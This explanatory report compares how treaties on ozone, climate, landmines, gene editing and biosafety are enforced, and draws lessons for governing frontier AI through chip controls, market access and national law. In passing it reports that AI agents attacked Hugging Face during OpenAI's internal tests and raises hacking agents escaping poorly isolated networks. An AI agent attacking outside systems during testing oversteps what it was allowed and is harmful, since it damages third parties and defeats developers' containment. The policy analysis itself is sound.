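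The most serious known breach of the protocol involved CFC-11, which factories had used to make insulating foam. All countries should have stopped producing it by 2010. In May 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical illegally.

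The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, and nobody has firmly located the source of the rest.

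The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and expanded its monitoring. Global emissions of CFC-11 fell from an average of about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to 52,000 in 2019. Most of the remaining emissions came from old foam and equipment that still leak the gas.

The parties never formally punished China. Publicity was apparently enough to stop the cheating, perhaps because private companies were responsible and the government had little reason to defend them. It might not have stopped a government that had ordered the production itself. The fund also gave the other parties some influence, since China had accepted $150 million from it to close its CFC factories.

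Scientists could detect the illegal CFC-11 emissions without anyone's permission because the gas spreads through the atmosphere and leaves a measurable trace. The emissions still continued for about six years before anyone published evidence of them. A secret AI training run or weapons laboratory may release nothing that a distant monitoring station could recognise.

### Kyoto: a fine that members could avoid

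The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, in 2008–2012. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it had a precise penalty for missing a target. Jenish explains that a country had to make up its excess emissions in the next period, plus a further 30% of the excess. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes would therefore have to make up 130 million.

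This penalty resembles the fine in the middle column of the earlier table. A country could avoid it by leaving the treaty or by refusing a target for the next period. Even a country that accepted a target could negotiate a looser one to offset the penalty.

Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that meeting the target would mean sending C$14 billion abroad, since Canada would have had to buy emission credits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

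The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and China and India had no binding targets. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused targets for the second commitment period. As first designed, the protocol would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely one-fifth of global emissions, according to "Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding" in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

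Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol for its whole first commitment period met their targets, though nine had to buy credits or use similar arrangements. Many former communist countries met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Global emissions kept rising even though these countries complied.

Barrett warned at the time that the negotiators were concentrating on targets and dates when they should first have asked what kind of agreement they could enforce.

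### Paris: open to everyone, with no penalty

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own emissions target and must submit a stronger one every few years. Governments have no legal duty to meet their targets, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out. Political pressure is supposed to make them do so, but some may avoid criticising others because they have missed their own targets.

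This freedom helped attract more than 190 parties. Barrett had argued years earlier that if negotiators insist on including everyone and cannot punish outsiders, they would probably ask little of each member. Every country would then belong to the treaty but free ride within it by doing too little.

The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice, even though its terms are undemanding. It left in November 2020, during President Donald Trump's first term, and rejoined under President Joe Biden in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. The other parties had no way to punish either exit under the agreement. No other government followed after the first exit, so a treaty can survive the loss of the largest economy, although members also have little reason to leave a treaty when they have little to fear from it.

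### What a climate club might achieve

In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club of countries that would each charge at least an agreed price for every ton of carbon dioxide emitted within their borders. To penalize non-members, the club would put the same small percentage tariff on all imports from them.

Nordhaus first estimates the carbon price countries would set without cooperating. If each government considered only the damage its emissions do to its own country, ten countries of equal size would each set a price at a tenth of the level that would be best for all of them. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price would be about 12% of the best level.

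He then simulated 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff.

| Agreed carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if everyone joins | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All the possible gains at 3% |
| $25 | 18% | All the possible gains at 3% |
| $50 | 36% | Nearly all the possible gains at 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

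Suppose the carbon price is $25 and every other rich country has joined. Without a tariff on non-members, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, a difference of $44.1 billion. Much of the benefit of joining would come from American tariffs on countries that had not joined.

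In this model, the countries imposing the tariff gain from it, whereas many other punishments are weaker because they also hurt the countries imposing them. But the tariff can support only a limited carbon price. At $100, so many countries would rather pay a medium tariff than join that the average carbon price would be lower than in a club with a $50 price.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, which is doubtful after the trade wars of recent years. He acknowledges that governments would have to amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, adds that countries would struggle to agree on a carbon price when many cannot agree on one at home. The simulation is therefore more useful as evidence that a modest penalty can change which countries join than as a guide to the right tariff.

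#### Carbon border charges in 2026

No government belongs to a climate club that imposes a tariff on imports from non-members. The G7 countries announced a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalties. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a surcharge of up to 10% on most imports from non-members, with high tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

The European Union has instead introduced a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. The charge has applied since January 2026, and importers are due to start paying it in February 2027 by buying certificates. The United Kingdom plans a similar charge from January 2027.

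These charges protect European producers from cheaper competitors that pay nothing for carbon. They also give exporting countries some reason to set a carbon price, because the EU deducts what a producer has already paid at home. A government that charges for carbon can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

Nordhaus expected border charges to increase participation slightly at most, because they affect only the carbon in traded goods. American coal power stations, for example, are a large source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. Economists later simulated 64 countries and estimated that border charges alone would achieve 3.4% of the ideal cut in emissions, compared with 33% to 68% for a club with trade penalties.

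### Leaving the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million of them, but China, Russia and the United States never joined. For years the treaty seemed to show that states could give up a useful weapon without inspectors or penalties.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and they said they might need mines to slow an invasion. None broke the treaty by leaving, since each gave the required six months' notice.

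If a country withdraws from the convention during a war, the withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. This rule is meant to hold members to their promise when they are most tempted to break it, but it also encourages a government that fears war to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war when it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The text has no procedure for suspension, and several members objected.

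A trade penalty would probably not have kept the five countries in the treaty. They feared for their survival, and many of the members that would have had to impose it were allies who shared that fear. The departures also show a limit of the 100-state model, in which every state's restraint has equal value. Finland needs Russia to promise not to use mines, and gains little security from the same promise by Portugal.

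An AI treaty without the United States or China would have the same weakness. Smaller members might stay if they had no frontier systems to give up, but a member with a serious AI industry would be under pressure to leave as soon as an outsider seemed to be gaining a military advantage.

### What outsiders could lose in AI

To copy the Montreal Protocol, members of an AI treaty would need to control something that outsiders want and cannot easily get elsewhere, and be willing to withhold it.

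#### Chips and cloud services

The United States holds about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the United States and China belonged to a treaty, its members could deny outsiders most new chips, and their cloud companies could refuse to rent computing time to outsiders. Few countries outside the treaty could then train a frontier system.

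If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the other countries would be trying to influence a country with far more computing capacity than they had. They could still withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese processors or South Korean memory. But all three governments depend on American military support, and an embargo would hurt their own companies. It also wouldn't disable the chips already in American data centres.

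China is more exposed to a chip embargo. The US Congress probably has majorities in both parties for stronger export controls, and Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that these would strengthen the American position in any treaty negotiation. They would do so only if the United States offered to relax them if China joined, because China has no reason to join a treaty if it will lose access to the chips either way.

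#### Access to the best models

Governments can also withhold access to AI systems. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company extended access to Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Winter-Levy (2026) sees this as a reminder that most of the world depends on American decisions for access to frontier AI.

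How much an excluded country loses depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or freely available alternatives. In September 2026 the software organisation Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). With a gap that small, exclusion would be an inconvenience for most uses, though perhaps a serious loss for cyber defence. If the gap grew to several years, the threat of exclusion would be much stronger.

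A large gap would also make the leading country harder to restrain. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a bargain in which American allies would keep supplying chips and the United States would keep giving them access to its best AI systems. The allies might worry that a United States with superintelligence would no longer need their chips. As a safeguard, Forethought suggests letting the allies disable or even destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Any American government would be very unlikely to accept this.

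#### Access to customers

Countries without frontier AI developers can still control foreign developers' access to their markets. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers (influential countries other than the two AI superpowers) use their combined markets as leverage, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Companies would have to let governments test their systems before release and accept independent audits, or lose the right to sell them in those countries. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. They want the group to agree on a safety programme and limits for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

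The plan does not need American or Chinese consent. It targets companies, which care about revenue. A developer that had paid for testing to enter one market could use the same results in the others. The plan resembles the rule that let ports detain oil tankers lacking the right certificate.

As with the trade penalty in the model, the number of participants matters. A company might abandon one medium-sized country but would be reluctant to lose India, Japan and the EU together. Businesses in the participating countries would have to do without any system whose developer refused. Those countries would also have to prepare for American retaliation, because Trump has already threatened tariffs over other countries' rules for technology companies.

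More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. Twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models, though the United Kingdom did not sign it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But the statement did not commit any signatory to closing a market.

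Others doubt that middle powers yet have the strength or the motive. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser thought Canada lacked the bargaining power and needed a coalition of middle powers to gain it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks safety advocates should help these countries pursue their national interests instead of promoting global governance. Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, support joint action but want it to remain modest and avoid confrontation with either superpower.

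The adviser's doubt is partly an argument for the proposal, because a combined market could give these countries bargaining power that none of them has alone. The objection about national interests is harder to answer. A government that fears losing access to the best models will hesitate to set conditions, and each middle power will be tempted to free ride by welcoming the companies and leaving the conditions to others.

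Market access also cannot influence a developer that does not need to sell its system. A government could train a military model for its own use, and a company could use an unreleased model for its own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal tests, and a rule about tests before sale might not have covered them. A condition on market access would have to apply to how a company develops its systems as well as to the finished product.

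### What outsiders could lose in biotechnology

The Chemical Weapons Convention already penalises non-members through trade. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading with them in the weapons ingredients listed in Schedule 2. In 1997 American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the convention, partly because they feared losing sales if the United States stayed out.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent ban on ordinary trade with non-members. Such a ban could cover synthetic DNA, microbial strains, fermenters or specialised laboratory enzymes. It would add few members, because only eight countries are still outside the convention. Members that cheat are the more serious danger. A rule that suspended supplies to violators as well as outsiders would be more useful, if someone could establish who the violators were.

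Withholding biological materials can also harm people outside the dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu virus samples to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The refusal led to a new agreement on sharing the benefits, but meanwhile scientists had less information about a virus that might have caused a pandemic. Countries that cut off a violator's supply of diagnostic tests or vaccine ingredients would take a similar risk with their own citizens' health.

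Conditional market access already works to some extent for modified crops. The United States never joined the Cartagena Protocol, but its farmers must meet member countries' import rules to sell modified maize or soybeans there. These rules can be enforced because exporters need the buyers and customs offices can stop shipments.

A ban on heritable gene editing would be harder to enforce through trade restrictions, because a clinic treats patients who travel to it and exports no product. Members could forbid their companies to supply such clinics and their scientists to work there, but ordinary fertility clinics need much of the same equipment. If one country allowed the procedure and earned enough from foreign patients, members would need to threaten it with a penalty outside biotechnology, much as Nordhaus would use a tariff to enforce climate policy.

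## National compliance: how states police themselves, and where it fails

Germany and the United Kingdom stayed out of the Oviedo Convention, which bans heritable gene editing. Germany thought it protected research subjects too weakly, and Britain thought it was too strict about embryo research. Yet both countries ban heritable editing under their own laws, and a British doctor who implanted an edited embryo could go to prison for ten years. A government can therefore meet a treaty's requirements without joining it. Joining may also achieve very little, because the treaty doesn't affect what laboratories do until the country passes a law and applies it.

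### From the treaty text to the laboratory

British fertility law includes all the steps a state normally takes to carry out a treaty duty. A statute forbids placing an embryo with altered nuclear DNA in a woman. A regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, licenses every fertility clinic and every laboratory that works on human embryos. In 2016 it let Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London edit embryos for research, on condition that they never implanted one. Its inspectors visit clinics at least every two years, and it can withdraw a licence long before a case reaches court. Prosecutors deal with anyone who breaks the law.

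A rule can fail at any of these steps, usually for one of four reasons.

| Reason | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No will | The government does not want to enforce the rule, or is itself the offender | The Soviet biological weapons programme |
| No capacity | The government lacks money, equipment or trained staff | A party to the Cartagena Protocol with nobody who can assess a modified seed |
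| A loophole | The law misses the activity or sets no penalty for it | China's rules on embryo editing before 2021 |
| A move abroad | The activity continues in a country without the rule | A New York doctor's use of a Mexican clinic in 2016 |

Foreign money and advice can help states hire the staff they lack and close some loopholes, but a country with excellent laws can do little about gaps in its neighbours' laws.

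### He Jiankui and Chinese law

When He Jiankui implanted edited embryos in 2018, Chinese health rules from 2003 already barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but no criminal statute mentioned the act. The rules relied on hospitals and their ethics committees, and He's team got past them with false regulatory paperwork, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* recounts. Chinese clinics were also not allowed to treat people with HIV, so the team had other men take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers.

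The authorities learned of He Jiankui's project when a journalist found the trial's registration and He announced the births himself. No inspector had discovered it. He wanted to be famous for the work, and a scientist who preferred secrecy might have gone unnoticed for years.

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, received lighter sentences. The court also confirmed the birth of a third gene-edited child. The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* reports that all three men pleaded guilty and that He was out of prison by April 2022. The court found that the men had knowingly broken national regulations and ethical principles, Chemistry World reported. But the criminal charge depended on their not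 having licences to practise medicine, so a licensed doctor who had done the same thing might have escaped it.

China then closed this loophole. Article 336 of its criminal code now covers anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, and the worst cases carry up to seven years in prison. The change took effect in March 2021, more than a year after the court convicted He under the older offence, although BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls it retrospective.

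The Chinese scientists quoted in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* expected the sentences to deter others. They may have been right, since nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. National enforcement worked reasonably well after the births, but it did not help the three children, whose doctors could not know what the editing had done to them.

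The Oviedo Convention did not apply to He Jiankui because China was not a party. Even if China had joined, its own prosecutors would have handled the case, because the convention requires each party to provide penalties in its own law and no international prosecutor or court can try a scientist under it. Membership would mainly have obliged China to enact the missing penalty before 2018 instead of after.

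### Where companies look for permission

At least two American companies were working towards heritable editing in September 2026, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Scientists at Origin Genomics in New York use stem cells from donated embryos to test which editing tools might correct an inherited disease. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI.

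NPR describes the creation of babies from edited embryos as illegal in the United States. Nobody may begin a clinical trial of such a treatment without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since December 2015 Congress has used the annual budget law to stop the agency from considering any application. This ban is effective only as long as Congress renews it each year. It does not cover privately funded laboratory research, so Origin can do its present work legally.

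Origin Genomics said at its launch that it was only doing research and would operate only in the United States, under independent ethics review. It also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement, which swaps faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus for a donor's, if Congress or a state legalises it. Preventive's managers have considered doing early research in a country with looser rules, perhaps the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that draws on British and American press reports. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results before it considers a trial.

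For now, these cautious promises come mostly from the companies themselves. Others in the field want to go beyond disease. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where some participants hoped to engineer smarter and stronger children. It names a third company, Bootstrap Bio, and reports that Origin's predecessor, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out.

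#### How many havens it takes

A regulatory haven is a country where people can do what their own country forbids. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries on heritable genome editing. Of the 96 countries with relevant documents, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. This is broad agreement for a subject with no global treaty, but in about 30 countries the law was silent or unclear.

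A single haven, meaning a country without an effective ban, could be enough to undermine the bans elsewhere, because patients can travel. Suppose that 50 countries have clinics capable of the procedure, and that each has a 98% chance of keeping an effective ban for the next decade. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 bans last is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A haven would then be more likely than not, even though each country looks reliable. Governments influence one another, so the real figure could be higher or lower. A scandal might lead many countries to tighten their laws at once, while the birth of a healthy baby might lead many to loosen them.

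Doctors can get around one country's rules by doing part of a procedure in another, as has already happened with mitochondrial replacement. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after his team had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were no rules against it. The FDA told him the next year to stop marketing the technique, but it could do nothing about the birth.

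Governments can narrow this gap by applying their laws to citizens abroad. Britain, for example, can prosecute a British national who makes a biological weapon in another country. A similar law on embryo editing would deter British doctors and investors, but it would not apply to foreign ones. Prosecutors would also need witnesses and medical records from a country whose government had little reason to provide them.

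### The Cartagena Protocol and the importer's choice

Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, find no comprehensive global framework for the risks of bioengineering, only overlapping treaties, organisations and networks. The Cartagena Protocol, one of the more developed of these, leaves the main decision to each importing country.

An exporter who wants to ship a modified seed for planting must notify the importing government before the first shipment. The government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and is supposed to decide within 270, after a scientific risk assessment that it can ask the exporter to pay for. It can refuse even when the science is uncertain. The exporter cannot treat silence as consent. Modified grain for food or animal feed follows a lighter procedure, in which governments post their approvals and import rules on a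 shared website.

This works for seed, which passes through customs, but badly for an organism that spreads by itself. Some laboratories are developing gene drives, genetic changes that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit and that can therefore spread through a wild population. A modified mosquito can fly across a border without the neighbouring government having approved its import. The protocol requires a government to warn its neighbours when it learns of such an escape, but gives them no veto over the original release.

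Updating the protocol for such organisms has gone slowly. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty, agreed a binding protocol on modified organisms in 2000 and two more biotechnology agreements in 2010. Their later decisions have been weaker:

- In 2022 the Cartagena parties ordered guidance on assessing the risks of gene-drive mosquitoes, but none on modified fish. The guidance is voluntary. In 2024 they "welcomed" it, a weaker step than adopting it, and chose no further subjects.
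- Parties disagree about whether a plant counts as a modified organism when its breeders have edited its genes without adding foreign DNA. The protocol's compliance committee raised the problem, and the parties responded by collecting information about national laws. The same seed can therefore need approval in one country and none in the next.
- A group of experts picked out five developments in synthetic biology for governments to consider, including vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals and the combination of AI with biology. In 2024 the parties merely noted the group's work. They moved on to a plan for helping countries build up their own expertise.

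That last decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), still endorses a precautionary approach in its opening lines. According to Third World Network, a campaign group critical of modified organisms, some governments with biotechnology interests tried to end the regular search for new risks altogether, arguing that the Cartagena Protocol already covered the risks.

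The decline is only partial. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals*, by employees of the chemical company BASF, points out that the 2022 biodiversity plan, which 196 countries adopted, has a separate target for biosafety. But the target largely repeats duties that parties already had.

Politics explains much of this. In the 1990s most developing countries expected to import modified crops and wanted strong controls. Brazil, China and India now have large biotechnology industries, and the EU has been considering lighter rules for some edited crops. Defenders of the newer decisions could fairly argue that 30 years of experience with modified crops has given governments less to fear from maize, but this argument is much weaker for gene drives and self-spreading vaccines, where nobody has comparable experience. EBSA's *Keeping pace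 with synthetic biology* (2026) reports from an online forum held under the convention that laboratories are combining AI with automated equipment that can design, build and test new biological systems with much less human help.

### The AI convention and its exemptions

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves even more to national choice, both in how parties treat private companies and in its exemption for national security. A government that used one face-recognition system to catch benefit fraud and to track suspected spies would owe people the convention's protections in the first case but could exempt the second. Exempt activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, but the convention leaves the government concerned to decide whether they do.

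Critics objected to these terms before governments had finished the text. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the negotiations for civil society groups, complained that the principles were too broad and had too many caveats to enforce. She objected in particular to the security exemption and the lighter treatment of private firms. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that such general wording would lead parties to apply the convention differently.

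The negotiators made these concessions to attract more countries. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all took part in the talks and later signed, and stricter duties on companies would probably have kept some of them out. Treaties often trade strict terms for wider participation, but the convention has gained little from this so far because none of the four has ratified. It does require each party to set up independent oversight at home, which could matter if a country without an AI regulator ratifies.

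### A duty to legislate that nobody had to accept

On paper, Resolution 1540 leaves governments no choice about whether to legislate. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The network had sold equipment for making nuclear bombs to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties restrained governments rather than private suppliers, and several countries where the network did business had no law that clearly forbade the suppliers' activities.

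The resolution requires every UN member to close such gaps, secure dangerous materials and control exports. But each state writes its own law and decides what counts as "appropriate" and "effective". A committee of the Security Council collects reports and puts governments that need help in touch with those that offer it, but it cannot inspect laboratories or fine governments. More than 180 states have submitted at least one report, though filing a report does not prove that anyone in the country checks what is in a laboratory's freezers. Controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear ones.

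India and Pakistan, among others, also questioned whether 15 states should write laws for the whole UN membership. The objection has some force, because five of the 15 can veto any rule that would inconvenience them. But no conference of 190 governments could have produced a binding duty for everyone in a few months. The resolution helps countries that want to comply but lack the means, because it gives their officials a reason to ask for a budget and somewhere to ask for help. It helps far less where a government is protecting the offender.

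### What fills the gap for AI

No global treaty on frontier AI is in force, so companies answer to national and European law, where it exists, and to their own pledges.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers some foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU. An American developer that sells to customers in Paris must document its model. If the model is among the most powerful, the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

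The European Commission enforces these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, the largest penalty attached to any rule on frontier AI. A company with sales of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

The EU's leverage is access to its customers, which a company can choose to give up. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation. The AI Act also doesn't cover military and national security uses, or models built purely for research. It may not cover systems that a company uses only inside its own laboratories in America.

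#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed an agreement with President Donald Trump. They promised "robust internal controls" against hacking and partnerships with outside auditors. The one-page document mentions no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

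Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency, since the accord would let them report to the company's own leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

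The Federal Trade Commission may offer one indirect route to a penalty. It can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has punished firms for breaking their own published privacy promises. It might treat a broken safety promise the same way. Nobody has tried this with the accord, and a one-page text with few details would be hard to use as evidence of deception.

#### The Paris Call

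French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 that produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both promised to share warnings of serious incidents and publish non-sensitive evaluation results.

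Accounts differ on who signed the Paris Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the same nine governments as the Dutch account, but as attending the meeting. The Dutch government may have counted everyone present, or the three countries missing from Stanciuc's list may have signed slightly later, since the declaration remains open.

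The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

Unlike a rule about sales, the Paris Call's promise on shutdowns expressly includes training and internal use, so it covers internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The declaration also leaves the hardest task, setting safety standards, to national governments. Signatories commit themselves to "strict compliance" with standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so where a country has no such standards, there is nothing to comply with.

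Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text. But he expected it to fail unless regulators followed up, because voluntary standards had failed before.

| Measure | Who is covered | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply the EU market, wherever they are based | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales for general-purpose models; orders to withdraw a model |
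| White House accord | Six American companies | No stated consequence |
| Paris Call | Six or nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | No stated consequence |

A company that signed both pledges and broke them would currently owe no fine, but the pledges could still be useful. They give employees, journalists and voters a written promise to hold a company to, and a legislature can later turn that promise into law. California passed the first American law on audit standards for AI in September 2026.

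### What national control does well

Despite this record, governments do several things better than an international body could, which is a reason to leave them some role in policing compliance.

Voters can remove a government whose rules they dislike. This matters for heritable editing because people who agree on the medical facts still disagree about whether it is wrong. In 2015, after years of public consultation, the British parliament voted to allow mitochondrial replacement. Other democracies considered similar evidence and kept their bans. A single world rule would have overridden one group or the other, leaving the losers no practical way to vote against it. This argument for national rules is weaker in countries without free elections.

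National officials also know local conditions. Modified maize that poses little risk in Iowa could cross with traditional varieties in Mexico, where farmers first domesticated the crop. The Cartagena Protocol lets the Mexican government assess that risk itself.

Differences between countries' rules also produce evidence. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births after mitochondrial replacement under the British licensing system, which approves each case separately. Regulators elsewhere can follow those children's health before deciding. The same approach makes sense for much of AI regulation because the rules are so new. Libnanews reported that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor AI models in different ways.

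A single government can act faster than the parties to a treaty. China made implanting edited embryos a crime within about two years of He Jiankui's announcement that he had helped create gene-edited babies, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued about verification for more than two decades. But a government can also remove its own rules quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

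The case for letting countries experiment is strongest when the harm from a mistake would stay within the country that made it. If Britain turned out to be wrong about mitochondrial replacement, the harm would fall on a small number of British families, and other countries could learn from it. A government that released a gene drive, or let a company test hacking agents on a poorly isolated network, would also put neighbouring countries at risk.

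## Global enforcement: the designs proposed and the talks under way

A badly policed laboratory or data centre can harm people in other countries, so those countries' governments have reason to want a say in who checks it. They could ask for anything from a look at the national regulator's files every few years to an international body taking over the site.

### Four degrees of authority

| What the international body does | Model | What stays with each government |
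|---|---|---|
| Audits national regulators | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Licensing, inspecting and punishing airlines |
| Inspects sites | The nuclear and chemical inspectorates | Running the sites; deciding on penalties, together with other governments |
| Rules on disputes and authorises penalties | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Imposing the penalty |
| Owns or runs the dangerous activity | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which never took effect | Only work that the body considers safe |

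A body can have one of these powers without the ones above it in the table. The WTO can authorise penalties worth billions of dollars, but it has no inspectors.

ICAO, a UN agency, grew out of a conference of more than 50 nations in Chicago in 1944. It writes common safety rules, which now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, and national regulators apply them, according to [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter from the United Nations Foundation. A government that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Since 1999 ICAO has also sent auditors to check whether each regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to do its job.

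ICAO cannot ground an airline, but governments can refuse to let the airline's planes land in their countries. In 2015, after an audit, ICAO warned that Thailand's regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

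The nuclear and chemical inspectorates send their own inspectors to sites but leave serious punishment to governments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security agreements and lists facility inspections among the core powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

At the WTO, a country that accuses another of breaking trade rules must normally allow 60 days for talks before asking a panel of experts to rule. If the loser does not change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, up to the value of the trade it is losing. In 2019 arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus.

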